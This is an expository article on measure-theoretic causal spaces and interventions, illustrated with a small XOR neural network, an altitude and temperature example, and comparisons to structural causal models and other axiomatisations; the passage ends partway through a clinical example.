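# Causal spaces and their application to neural network computation

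## Probability, interventions and the parts of a neural network

A causal space is a mathematical model of a system whose parts someone can set to chosen values. It combines a probability model of the undisturbed system with a family of rules that describe how the whole system behaves when a given part is set to a given value. *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2023) proposed causal spaces as a foundation for the theory of causality, building directly on Andrey Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms of probability.

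A trained neural network is convenient to think about in these terms because an engineer can inspect and change every number inside it. The engineer can stop the computation partway, overwrite an intermediate number and let the rest run. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, do this routinely. The conclusions they can draw depend on whether they set a number or only observed it.

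Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate the difference with a language model that refuses some prompts (y = 1) and complies with others (y = 0). Let h be some of the model's internal numbers. To test whether h predicts refusal, one checks whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). To test whether changing h affects refusal, one replaces h with a fixed value h̃, leaves the rest of the computation alone, and compares the resulting refusal rate, p(y | do(h := h̃)), with the ordinary one. An earlier stage of the network may encode some other concept that drives both h and the refusal, so h could predict refusal very well even if overwriting it changed nothing. Joshi and colleagues point to similar cases in practice, where a simple classifier reads a concept off a model's internal numbers with high accuracy, but pushing those numbers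 in the direction the classifier uses doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour.

Conditional probability is the standard mathematical object for answering the first question. The second needs a different kind of object, and causal spaces are one proposal. Nobody appears to have published an application of causal spaces to a trained network, so we have to work out from the definitions whether they suit networks.

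### Units, layers and a network small enough to do by hand

The smallest working part of a network is the unit. In Stanford's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and another number, called the bias, and passes the sum z through a nonlinear function. The function's output is the unit's activation. Perhaps the most common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z).

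Units that work at the same stage form a layer. The first layer computes its activations from the input x, the second computes its activations from those of the first, and so on to the output. Training sets the weights and biases, which do not change afterwards, so the activations are then a fixed function of the input. Any randomness in the activations comes from randomness in the input.

One very small network will supply the numbers from here on. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), the function of two bits that equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. The design comes from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville; Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce its hidden layer, in which all the weights are 1 and the two biases are 0 and −1. With input bits x1 and x2, the two hidden units and the output are

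h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

h1 is the number of ones in the input, and h2 is nonzero only when both bits are 1. In that case h1 is 2, which would be the wrong answer, so the output subtracts 2·h2 to cancel it.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the two bits are fair and independent, like two coin tosses, so each row of the table comes up a quarter of the time.

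Most large language models use a design called the transformer. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. For each token position, the model carries a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer adds its results to that vector. An attention head is a component inside a layer that takes a weighted average of information from other positions and adds the result to the residual stream at its own position. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token on its list. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities. The model then adds the new token to the text and repeats the computation.

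Interpretability researchers commonly edit activations in three ways. Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, usually zero or the component's average over a dataset. Activation patching runs the network on one input and replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes steering as adding a chosen vector to the activation to strengthen or weaken some behaviour.

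Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example of patching in a transformer that classifies sounds. While the model processed a recording of rain, which it classified correctly without patching, they replaced the activation of one module in the first block with the activation from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The model's raw score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, enough to change its answer. Patching the same kind of module in only the second block or only the third also changed the answer.

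### The vocabulary of probability

Causal spaces use the measure-theoretic version of probability, and that version comes with terms that the XOR network can illustrate.

An outcome is one complete description of what happened. The two input bits have four possible outcomes, each a pair such as (0, 1). An event is a set of outcomes. For example, the event "the bits differ" is the set containing (0, 1) and (1, 0).

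A sigma-algebra is the collection of events to which the model assigns probabilities. It must contain the set of all outcomes, the complement of any event it contains, and the union of any sequence of events it contains. With four outcomes, the sigma-algebra can consist of all 16 subsets, but it can also be smaller, such as the one containing only the empty set, "x1 = 0", "x1 = 1" and the full set. This smaller collection suits an observer who can see x1 but not x2, and causal spaces use such collections to specify which part of a system an intervention acts on. On the real line, no consistent notion of length covers every subset, so mathematicians use a smaller sigma-algebra that still contains every interval.

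A probability measure gives each event a number between 0 and 1. The empty set gets 0 and the set of all outcomes gets 1. If events do not overlap, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities, even for an infinite sequence of events. In the example, each pair of bits has probability 1/4, so "the bits differ" has probability 1/2. The set of outcomes, the sigma-algebra and the measure make up a probability space.

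A product space describes several quantities at once. Each outcome is a list with one entry, called a coordinate, for each quantity, and statements like "x1 lies in A and x2 lies in B" generate the events. The two bits form a product space, and so does the full network, with the five coordinates (x1, x2, h1, h2, y). The last three coordinates can be any real numbers, so this space contains many outcomes that are not in the table above, such as (0, 0, 7, −3, 13). The network never produces this outcome on its own, and the measure gives it probability zero, but forcing h1 to 7 and h2 to −3 on the input (0, 0) would produce it.

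A point mass puts all the probability on a single outcome, so an event has probability 1 if it contains that outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Setting x1 to 0 by hand gives x1 the point mass at 0.

The pushforward of a measure through a function is the probability law of the function's result. To find the probability that the result lies in a set B, one adds up the probability of all the outcomes that the function sends into B. (The function must be measurable, meaning that those outcomes always form an event.) Pushing the four equally likely pairs through x1 + x2 gives 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Pushing them through the whole network gives the observed law of (h1, h2, y):

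- (0, 0, 0) with probability 1/4
- (1, 0, 1) with probability 1/2
- (2, 1, 0) with probability 1/4

### Observing h2 = 0 and forcing it

The conditional probability of an event A given an event B is P(A and B) divided by P(B). It is the share of B's probability that falls inside A. In the XOR network, h2 = 0 has probability 3/4, and h2 = 0 and y = 1 occur together with probability 1/2. Someone who observes h2 = 0 should therefore give y = 1 a probability of 2/3.

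If we now force h2 to 0 on every run, the inputs are still fair bits and h1 still counts the ones, but the output becomes y = h1 − 0, which is the number of ones.

| Value of y | Probability after observing h2 = 0 | Probability after forcing h2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

Forcing h2 = 0, rather than observing it, lowers the probability of y = 1 from 2/3 to 1/2 and produces an output, y = 2, that the network never gives in normal running. Observing h2 = 0 rules out the input pair (1, 1) and leaves the other three pairs at 1/3 each. Forcing h2 = 0 gives no information about the inputs, so (1, 1) still occurs a quarter of the time. When it does, the correction that normally reduces the count of two to zero is missing, and the output is 2.

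In interpretability, this is called a zero ablation of h2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. Here the output is wrong on one input pair and right on the other three, so whether h2 counts as necessary depends on which inputs the experimenter uses and how often each one appears.

Park and colleagues make the same contrast with Brownian motion, a random path that models the movement of a particle suspended in a fluid. If we learn that the path is at 0 at time 1, we also learn about its earlier course, which must have been heading back towards 0. If we force the path to 0 at time 1, its earlier course stays the same, and the path jumps to 0 and starts afresh from there.

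Such calculations are usually written as a structural causal model, or SCM, which has variables X1, …, Xd and an assignment for each, Xj := fj(PAj, Nj). PAj are the parents of Xj, the other variables on which it directly depends, and Nj is a noise term. The noise terms are independent, and in the basic version no chain of parents leads from a variable back to itself. Drawing the noise and working through the assignments in order gives the observed law. The do-operation, do(Xj := c), replaces the assignment for Xj with the constant c and leaves every other assignment unchanged. The XOR network is an SCM in which the two bits are pure noise and h1, h2 and y have assignments without noise. The right-hand column of the table is the law of y under do(h2 := 0).

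### Values that never occur

Suppose that someone forces h2 to 1/2. The event h2 = 1/2 has probability zero in the undisturbed network, so the formula for conditional probability gives zero divided by zero, and further observation of that network would not help. The forced network still has a definite output, h1 − 1, which takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

The difficulty gets worse when a quantity varies continuously, because each exact value may then have probability zero, including the values that occur. The general theory defines conditional probability through averages, so any function that gives the right averages over the observable events qualifies. Two such functions can disagree on any set of values whose total probability is zero. This is harmless for prediction, but it leaves a gap for someone who wants to set an activation to one particular vector,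 because the theory does not determine the conditional probability at a single point of probability zero. An ablated or steered activation may well be a vector that the model never produces without intervention.

A probability kernel fills the gap by definition. It is a rule K that assigns to every starting point x a probability measure K(x, ·), such that for each event B the number K(x, B) is a measurable function of x. (This sense of "kernel" is unrelated to GPU kernels and to the kernel methods of machine learning.) The effect of forcing h2 on the output is a kernel. When h2 is forced to any real number c, y takes the values −2c, 1 − 2c and 2 − 2c with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Setting c = 0 recovers the table above, c = 1/2 gives the case just discussed, and the same formula applies at c = 40.

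*Causal Spaces* (Park, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025), a set of talk slides, offers "conditional distribution" as the intuition for a kernel. The two have the same form, since both take a value and return a probability law. But a kernel need not come from conditioning. For example, the kernel for forcing h2 gives 1/2 where conditioning gives 2/3. Readers who think in SCMs may prefer the comparison in *Symmetries and Causality* (2026), in which a function f with a noise term η corresponds to the kernel that sends x to the law of f(x, η). Without noise, that law is a point mass at f(x), so a deterministic network layer is also a kernel.

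The kernel for h2 describes how forcing one quantity affects one other. A causal space needs a kernel for every set of coordinates that someone might force, and each kernel gives the probability distribution of the whole system. Causal spaces take these kernels as their starting point. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) notes that an SCM instead encodes causality through structural equations.

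## The definition of a causal space

Probability theory starts from a process that generates data and works out which data to expect, while statistics infers the process from the data. Park and colleagues divide the study of causality in the same way. Causal reasoning starts from a known system and works out what interventions would do to it, while causal discovery tries to recover the system from data. Probability theory has axioms that almost everyone in the field accepts, but causal reasoning has several competing models and no agreed axioms. Park and colleagues propose axioms for it that add causal objects directly to a probability space.

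Park and colleagues' view of causality centres on manipulation. When someone changes one part of a system, the theory has to give the behaviour of the rest. A causal space specifies the resulting probability laws directly, whereas an SCM yields them only after a calculation. They also point out that defining an SCM requires assumptions, such as a finite number of variables.

They stress that they are not criticising or trying to replace the existing frameworks, which they expect people to keep using. They also consider only general causal claims, such as "smoking makes lung cancer more likely". They leave questions about particular cases, such as whether Bob got lung cancer because he smoked for 30 years, to future work.

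### The four parts and the two axioms

A causal space has four parts, written (Ω, H, P, K).

Ω is the set of outcomes, and it must be a product space. The letter ω stands for a single outcome, and the index set T contains one label for each coordinate. In the XOR network, T = {x1, x2, h1, h2, y}. T may also be infinite. A Brownian path, for instance, needs a coordinate for every instant of time. (When T is uncountable, all the coordinates must share one well-behaved space of values, such as the real line.)

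H is the sigma-algebra of events on Ω. For each subset S of T, the sigma-algebra H_S contains the events in H that someone could check by looking only at the coordinates in S. If S = {h2}, then "h2 is at least 1" belongs to H_S and "y = 0" does not.

P is the observational measure, the probability law of the system when nobody intervenes.

K is the causal mechanism, a family with one kernel K_S for every subset S of T. The number K_S(ω, A) is the probability of the event A when someone forces the coordinates in S to the values that they have in ω. The kernel has to be measurable with respect to H_S, so the entries of ω outside S make no difference to it. A network with five coordinates has 32 subsets and therefore 32 causal kernels. (Some of the literature calls these objects Markov kernels, a name that Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024), in *Products, Abstractions, and Inclusions of Causal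 Spaces*, give as an alternative.)

The kernels must satisfy two axioms:

(i) K_∅(ω, A) = P(A), for every outcome ω and every event A in H.

(ii) K_S(ω, A ∩ B) = 1_A(ω) · K_S(ω, B), for every ω, every A in H_S and every B in H.

Here 1_A(ω) equals 1 if ω lies in A and 0 if it doesn't.

Axiom (i) means that forcing no coordinates leaves the probabilities unchanged. Axiom (ii) means that forced coordinates keep their forced values. Setting B = Ω gives K_S(ω, A) = 1_A(ω), so any event that concerns only the forced coordinates has probability 1 or 0, depending on the forced values. For example, forcing h2 to 1/2 in the XOR network makes the probability of y = 0 equal to 1/2. The event "h2 = 1/2 and y = 0" then also has probability 1/2, and "h2 = 0 and y = 0" has probability 0.

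The general form of axiom (ii) follows from this special case, although it looks stronger. If a probability measure gives A probability 1, then "A and B" has the same probability as B, and if it gives A probability 0, then "A and B" also has probability 0.

Park and colleagues call axiom (i) "trivial intervention" and axiom (ii) "interventional determinism". They also allow the forced values to be drawn at random from a law Q. The new law of the system is then the average of the kernel over Q, and axiom (ii) guarantees that the forced coordinates have law Q after the intervention.

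The axioms fully determine two of the kernels. K_∅ is P, and K_T, which forces every coordinate, is the point mass at ω. In the XOR network, this leaves 30 kernels to specify. The definition has stayed the same since 2023, and both *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* and *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) restate it before adding to it.

The equation in axiom (ii) also holds for ordinary conditional probability. Someone who observes h2 = 0 is just as certain that h2 is 0 as someone who forces it. The axioms therefore do not distinguish forcing from observing, and a modeller may use a conditional probability as a causal kernel where that seems right. However, a causal kernel must satisfy the equation at every ω, whereas a conditional probability may violate it on a set of values with total probability zero.

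### Altitude and temperature

Park and colleagues illustrate the definition with two coordinates, a random location's altitude in metres and its temperature in degrees Celsius. P is a joint normal distribution with means 1000 and 10, variances 300 and 1, and covariance −15, so higher places tend to be colder.

The axioms fix K_∅ and the kernel that forces both coordinates. A modeller has to choose the other two kernels, for altitude and for temperature, based on what they know about the world.

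If someone changes the altitude of a location, its temperature should change too. Park and colleagues therefore take the kernel for altitude to be the conditional distribution of temperature given altitude. For jointly normal quantities the conditional distribution is again normal, and the standard formulas give its mean and variance when the altitude is e1:

mean = 10 + (−15/300) · (e1 − 1000) = (1200 − e1)/20

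variance = 1 − (−15)²/300 = 1 − 225/300 = 1/4

Both results match those in the paper. Fixing the altitude at 1000 metres leaves the mean temperature at 10 degrees but reduces the variance from 1 to 1/4, because altitude no longer contributes to it. Fixing the altitude at 1020 metres gives a mean of 9 degrees.

Heating a place does not move it up or down, so the kernel for temperature leaves the altitude with its original distribution, with mean 1000 and variance 300, whatever temperature e2 someone imposes. By contrast, the conditional distribution of altitude given an observed temperature e2 has mean 1000 − 15 · (e2 − 10) and variance 300 − 225 = 75. Someone who reads 12 degrees on a thermometer should therefore expect an altitude of about 970 metres, whereas heating the place to 12 degrees leaves the expected altitude at 1000.

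These formulas describe only the coordinate that is not forced. By axiom (ii), the forced coordinate takes its forced value with probability 1.

### Why the outcomes must form a product space

Kolmogorov's axioms allow any set of outcomes, so requiring a product space is a real restriction. Park and colleagues defend it with the example of a die whose six faces each have probability 1/6. If someone intervenes to give the face 6 probability 1, the other five faces must have probability 0, because the probabilities add up to 1. It would be odd to say that forcing a six *caused* the one not to come up, since this follows from arithmetic, however dice work. The only causal claim here is the description of the intervention.

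If we add a coin as another coordinate, giving the face 6 probability 1 places no arithmetical limit on the probability of heads. The coin might be unaffected, or somebody might turn it over whenever the die shows a six, and a kernel can record which. Causal claims require both possibilities to be open, and a product space leaves them open by allowing every combination of values.

The same reasoning explains why causal kernels exist only for sets of coordinates, not for arbitrary events. One such event is that the two input bits of the XOR network differ. Someone could bring this about by setting the bits to (0, 1), setting them to (1, 0), or tossing a coin to choose between the two, so "force the bits to differ" does not describe a single intervention. To specify one, we have to choose a probability distribution over both bits and then use the kernel for {x1, x2}.

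The choice of coordinates also implies which quantities can be set separately. Making h1 its own coordinate is reasonable because an engineer can overwrite it without changing the input bits. But if a layer's activations are coordinates, their average should not be another one, because nobody can change the average without changing at least one activation.

The restriction to product spaces is less limiting than it may seem. Park and colleagues note that the standard theorems for constructing probability spaces, due to Ionescu-Tulcea and Kolmogorov, already produce product spaces, both for sequences of trials and for processes in continuous time.

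The definition does not require that an intervention be possible in practice. Park and colleagues use the example of sunlight's effect on the temperature of the moon. Measuring this effect would mean covering up the sun, but a causal kernel can still give the temperature that would result.

### How much the axioms leave open

In the altitude example, we used our knowledge of geography to decide which kernel was the conditional distribution and which was not. The axioms also allow other choices, and each row of the following table gives a valid causal space with the same P.

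| Temperature when someone forces altitude | Altitude when someone forces temperature | What the causal space describes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional distribution | Unchanged | Altitude affects temperature |
| Unchanged | Conditional distribution | Temperature affects altitude |
| Conditional distribution | Conditional distribution | Each affects the other |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Neither affects the other, though they are correlated |

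The kernels also do not have to resemble P. For example, a causal space in which heating any location lowers it to sea level would satisfy both axioms.

Specifying a causal space on two binary coordinates, such as the input bits x1 and x2, takes 7 independent numbers. P takes 3, because it assigns probabilities to four outcomes and they must add up to 1. The kernel for x1 takes 2, the probability that x2 = 1 when x1 is forced to 0 and the probability that x2 = 1 when x1 is forced to 1. The kernel for x2 takes another 2. The kernel that forces both bits is a point mass and takes none. Since the XOR network receives two fair, independent bits, its four kernel numbers are all 1/2. But the axioms allow any four numbers between 0 and 1, regardless of the 3 that describe P.

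The count generalises to n binary coordinates. There are 2^k ways to force the coordinates in a set S of size k. Each leaves a law on the other n − k coordinates, and specifying that law takes 2^(n−k) − 1 numbers. The kernel K_S therefore needs 2^n − 2^k numbers, and summing over all subsets S gives 4^n − 3^n.

| Binary coordinates | Numbers needed for P alone | Numbers needed for the causal space |
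|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 37 |
| 5 | 31 | 781 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 989,527 |

A modeller could fill in such a list by hand only for a small system. For larger systems, the modeller needs a rule that generates the kernels, and the definition does not supply one.

The axioms also do not require kernels for different sets to agree with each other. Take three bits a, b and c. Suppose that forcing a to 0 always results in b = 1 and c = 0, while forcing a to 0 and b to 1 together always results in c = 1. Both axioms hold, but forcing b to the value it would have taken anyway has changed c, which could not happen in an acyclic SCM. A critic might say that the axioms are too weak to count as a theory of causality. The best reply is that Kolmogorov's axioms are weak in the same way, since they allow a model in which a fair coin comes up heads nine times out of ten, and the modeller has to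 find the right numbers. This only partly answers the objection, because an incorrect probability for a coin is an error about the world, while many people would regard the behaviour of a, b and c as an error about causation itself.

### Other proposals based on probability measures

The name "causal space" is older than the 2023 definition. Ortega (2014) used it in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* for a tree of nested events. The root is the set of all outcomes, and each branching splits an event into smaller ones, in the order the experiment settles them. To intervene so that an event happens, one finds the branchings where it could still either happen or not, gives probability zero to the branches on which it cannot happen, and rescales the others.

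In Ortega's example, an observer doesn't know whether the weather drives a barometer or the barometer drives the weather, and gives each hypothesis probability 1/2. Both hypotheses give the same joint distribution over weather and barometer readings, so seeing a low reading and then rain leaves these probabilities unchanged. If the observer instead sets the barometer to "low" by hand and then sees rain, the probability that the weather drives the barometer rises to 2/3, because in this model rain is now twice as probable under that hypothesis as under the other. The tree can represent uncertainty about the direction of causation, which Ortega notes a single causal graph cannot do.

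Park and colleagues object that the tree allows only countably many events of this kind, which excludes many common cases, and that it doesn't seem to accommodate cycles. Ortega acknowledges the limit to countable sets and says it keeps the sigma-algebras well defined. Like Park and colleagues, he did not intend his model to replace existing frameworks.

Park and colleagues discuss two other attempts. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier built an "information dependency model" on measurable spaces. Park and colleagues say it has difficulties with cycles, is restricted to countable sets of outcomes, and needs extra work before it can handle probabilities and interventions. Cabreros and Storey gave a measure-theoretic basis to the potential outcomes framework, in which each value of a treatment has its own outcome variable. Their version covers only finitely many discrete variables, so it excludes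 a ReLU activation, which can be any non-negative real number.

Sadeghi and Soo (2023), in *Axiomatization of Interventional Probability Distributions* (published in *Biometrika* in 2025), also start from interventional distributions but assume much more about them. They take a finite number of variables and, for each one, the joint distribution of the system after that variable is replaced with an independent random draw. A variable i is a cause of k if the two are dependent in the distribution for intervening on i. Sadeghi and Soo define direct causes and derive a causal graph from these distributions alone, without an observational distribution. Most other approaches assume the graph from the start. Further axioms connect the interventional distributions to an observational one when it is available.

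Sadeghi and Soo's main axiom is that causation is transitive, meaning that if i causes j and j causes k, then i causes k. Causal spaces have no such axiom, and Sadeghi and Soo give an example where transitivity fails. In it, i influences how many times someone tosses a fair coin, j is the whole sequence of tosses, and k is the result of the first toss. Then i affects j and j determines k, but i has no effect on k. They defend the axiom by arguing that anyone who draws causation as a graph already assumes transitivity, since directed paths in a graph are transitive.

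The XOR network with fair inputs also violates transitivity. Replacing x1 with a random bit changes h1, so x1 is a cause of h1. Replacing h1 with a random value changes y, so h1 is a cause of y. But x1 is not a cause of y, because x2 is a fair bit, so y is 1 half the time whether x1 is 0 or 1. The violation depends on the inputs being exactly fair. If each bit were 1 with probability 0.3, y would be 1 with probability 0.3 when x1 is forced to 0 and 0.7 when x1 is forced to 1, so x1 would be a cause of y and transitivity would hold.

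Sadeghi and Soo acknowledge that their theory considers only one intervention at a time, so it leaves out some cases in which several variables together cause an effect that none causes alone. A causal space can represent the network with fair inputs without modification. Its kernels for x1 and for x2 each leave y at even odds, while its kernel for the pair {x1, x2} makes y certain.

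## How an intervention produces a new causal space

Each kernel K_S gives the probability distribution of the whole system when someone forces the coordinates in S to fixed values. Experimenters may also draw the values at random, as in a drug trial, or intervene again on a system they have already changed. Park and colleagues cover both cases by treating an intervention as an operation that takes one causal space and returns another, with the same outcomes and events but a different measure and different kernels.

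Anyone who intervenes has to choose three things:

- a set U of coordinates to act on
- a probability measure Q on the events in H_U, which becomes the law of those coordinates
- an internal causal mechanism L on the coordinates in U, with one kernel L_V for every subset V of U, which satisfies the two axioms with Q as its observational measure

L describes how the coordinates in U would respond if someone later forced some of them. It does not affect the new measure.

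### The new measure

After the intervention, the probability of an event A is

P^do(U,Q)(A) = ∫ Q(du) K_U(u, A)

This is the average of K_U over Q, where u stands for a setting of the coordinates in U.

In the XOR network, let U = {h2} and let a fair coin decide whether h2 is 0 or 1. Forcing h2 to 0 gives y the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Forcing h2 to 1 gives y the values −2, −1 and 0 with the same probabilities. Averaging the two distributions gives y the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/8, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8.

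Intervening on h2 changes the distribution of y even if Q is the law that h2 already has, which is 0 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. The probability of y = 1 falls from 1/2 to 3/8 because h2, though it takes each value as often as before, no longer takes the value 1 on exactly those inputs that need the correction.

In the altitude and temperature example, suppose an intervention draws the altitude from a normal distribution with mean 1020 and variance 100. The temperature then has mean (1200 − 1020)/20 = 9 and variance 1/4 + 100/400 = 1/2, where 1/4 is the variance at a fixed altitude and 100/400 comes from the varying altitude. If the intervention instead draws the altitude from its original distribution, with mean 1000 and variance 300, the temperature has mean 10 and variance 1/4 + 3/4 = 1, the same as before the intervention. Drawing altitude from its original distribution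 changes nothing because the kernel for altitude is a conditional distribution, unlike the kernel for h2.

### The new kernels

The new causal space also needs a kernel for every set S that someone might force next. Park and colleagues define it as

K_S^do(U,Q,L)(ω, A) = ∫ L_{S∩U}(ω, du) K_{S∪U}((ω_{S∖U}, u), A)

where ω_{S∖U} stands for the forced values of the coordinates that are in S but not in U. The calculation runs as follows:

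1. Some of the forced coordinates may lie in U. L takes their values and returns a random setting u for the whole of U.
2. Together with the forced values outside U, this gives every coordinate in S∪U a value.
3. The original kernel K_{S∪U} carries those values to the rest of the system and gives the probability of A.
4. Averaging over u gives the answer.

To see why L matters, let U = {x1, x2}, and let Q make the two input bits equal, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally likely. The network now outputs 0 on every run. The axioms fix two of L's four kernels, so we still have to specify what happens when we force only x1 or only x2. One option is that forcing either bit leaves the other equally likely to be 0 or 1. Another is that x2 copies x1, so forcing x1 to 1 also makes x2 equal to 1, while forcing x2 leaves x1 equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both options give the same new measure but different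 new kernels.

| Next step | Probability of y = 1 if neither bit affects the other | Probability of y = 1 if x2 copies x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Force x1 to 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Force x2 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Park and colleagues prove that the new measure and kernels form a causal space. For axiom (i), take S to be empty. Then S∪U is U, and L_∅ is Q because L satisfies axiom (i), so the kernel formula reduces to the measure formula. Axiom (ii) requires the coordinates in S to keep their forced values. Those outside U do because K_{S∪U} forces them directly. For those inside U, L satisfies axiom (ii), so u already contains the forced values, and K_{S∪U} then forces u. Since the result is a causal space, we can intervene on it again with the same two formulas.

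### Intervening a second time

If S contains all of U, forcing the coordinates in S after an intervention on U overwrites that intervention, so K_S^do is K_S. For example, forcing h2 to 1/2 after the coin toss for h2 has the same result as in the untouched network. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* uses this to recover the average treatment effect, which is the mean outcome when everyone receives a treatment minus the mean outcome when nobody does. The baseline is the causal space in which nobody receives the treatment. Forcing the treatment in that space overwrites "no treatment", so the change in the mean outcome is the average treatment effect.

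If S lies inside U, L gives the distribution over the rest of U, and K_U gives the distribution over the rest of the system. The table above shows two such cases.

If S and U have no coordinates in common, only the L_∅ part of L enters the formula, and L_∅ is Q. The coordinates in U keep the law Q whatever values someone forces on S, so the result is the same as intervening on both sets at once with independent draws. Suppose a coin flip sets h2 and someone then forces x1 to 1. The four combinations of h1 (1 or 2) and h2 (0 or 1) are equally likely, so y takes the values −1, 0, 1 and 2 with probability 1/4 each. The order of the two interventions doesn't affect this law, because we can average over independent draws in either order.

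### Hard interventions

Park and colleagues call an intervention hard if its internal mechanism has no causal effects among the coordinates in U. Forcing some of them then leaves the others with the law that Q gave them, and the kernels simplify to

K_S^do(U,Q,hard)(ω, A) = ∫ Q(dv) K_{S∪U}((ω_S, v), A)

where v is a setting of the coordinates that are in U but not in S. The middle column of the table describes a hard intervention. Q makes the two bits equal on every run, yet forcing x1 to 1 leaves x2 a fair coin, because the formula uses the law of x2 on its own and not its law given x1. An intervention on a single coordinate is always hard, since L then has only two kernels and the axioms fix both.

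"Hard intervention" has a narrower meaning in the literature on SCMs, where it means setting a variable to a constant. This corresponds to a point mass for Q, whereas Park and colleagues' formal definition lets Q be random. Using a point mass also doesn't guarantee that an intervention is hard under their definition. For example, someone could set both bits to 0 and still choose an L in which x2 copies x1.

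Two later papers, *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* and *Counterfactual Spaces*, cite the 2023 definition but leave out L. They define an intervention by U and Q and give the hard formula for the new kernels. A reader who starts from these papers will therefore know only hard interventions and will not be able to describe the case in which x2 copies x1.

### What an intervention cannot do

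After an intervention on U, nothing outside U affects U. Suppose an event A concerns only the coordinates in U. Once u is known, K_{S∪U} gives A a probability of 1 or 0, so the new kernel reduces to L_{S∩U}(ω, A), which doesn't depend on the coordinates outside U. For example, once a coin flip sets h2, changing the input bits no longer changes h2. Similarly, once a heater holds a place at 20 degrees, the place's altitude no longer affects its temperature.

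Interventions can also create new causal effects only in limited cases. Suppose that forcing the coordinates in V never changes the probability of A, whatever else someone forces at the same time. Park and colleagues prove that this remains true after any intervention on a set U that shares no coordinates with V, and after any hard intervention, even if U and V overlap. A new effect can therefore come only from L, as when x2 starts to copy x1.

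The words "whatever else someone forces" are essential because an effect can stay hidden until another coordinate is forced. In the XOR network, forcing x1 alone leaves the output y at even odds. After a hard intervention that forces x2 to 0, y equals x1, so forcing x1 settles the output. The original space already contained this effect in the kernel for {x1, x2}. Park and colleagues show that whenever a set of coordinates has a hidden effect of this kind, some hard intervention reveals it for at least part of the set.

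### Sources and randomised trials

Park and colleagues call U a source of an event A if the causal kernel K_U(ω, A) is a version of the conditional probability of A given the coordinates in U. If this holds for every event, U is a global source. In the example with altitude and temperature, altitude is a global source but temperature is not.

In the XOR network, {x1, x2} is a global source, because forcing the bits to given values and observing those values lead to the same conclusions about everything else. {h2} is not a global source, because y = 1 has probability 1/2 after forcing h2 = 0 and 2/3 after observing it. The pair {h1, h2} is a source of events about y, because y = h1 − 2·h2 whether the activations are forced or observed. But it isn't a source of events about the inputs, because observing h1 = 0 and h2 = 0 implies that both bits are 0, while forcing these values tells us nothing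 about the bits. Adding a variable to a set can therefore make it a source of events about y, as adding h1 to {h2} does. It can also stop a set from being a global source. {x1} is one, but {x1, h2} is not, because observing x1 = 1 and h2 = 0 implies that x2 = 0, and forcing them does not.

Park and colleagues prove that intervening on U, with any Q and any L, turns U into a global source. The proof is short. Forcing U again overwrites the intervention, so the new kernel for U is still K_U. For any event B that concerns only U, axiom (ii) gives

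∫_B Q(du) K_U(u, A) = ∫ Q(du) K_U(u, A ∩ B) = P^do(U,Q)(A ∩ B)

and this is the equation that defines the conditional probability of A given U in the new space. Observing U after the intervention is therefore as informative as forcing U in the original system. When a fair coin decides h2, the event "h2 = 0 and y = 1" has probability 1/4 and h2 = 0 has probability 1/2. Someone who only watches the altered network and picks out the runs with h2 = 0 will find y = 1 in half of them, which is the answer for forcing and not the 2/3 from the original network.

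A randomised trial works for the same reason. In ordinary practice, doctors may give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, so the recovery rate among treated patients can differ from the rate if everyone took the drug. When the drug is assigned by coin flip, the two rates agree. However, conditional probabilities are fixed only for values that Q makes possible. A trial with doses of 0 and 1 does not reveal the effect of half a dose, and likewise setting h2 to 0 or 1 by coin flip does not reveal the effect of setting it to 1/2.

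The result need not hold for a smaller set V inside U. Park and colleagues prove it for V when the intervention is hard and Q makes the coordinates in V independent of the rest of U. Otherwise it can fail, as it does for the intervention that always makes the two bits equal. In the hard version, forcing x1 to 1 gives y = 1 with probability 1/2. But observing x1 = 1 implies that x2 = 1 too, so y must be 0. Similarly, if a trial always gives two drugs together, researchers cannot separate the drugs' effects using its data.

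### Predicting an intervention without carrying it out

Sometimes P is enough to work out the result of an intervention on U. Park and colleagues give a sufficient condition involving another set of coordinates, V. P and Q must determine the probability of A given U and V together in the intervened system. U must also either have no causal effect on V, be a source of V, or contain V. One can then find the probability of A for each setting of U and V and average the results. Park and colleagues note that this condition covers the "valid adjustments" of SCMs.

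Suppose that half the patients in a clinic are severely ill, and that doctors treat them more often than the others.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases |
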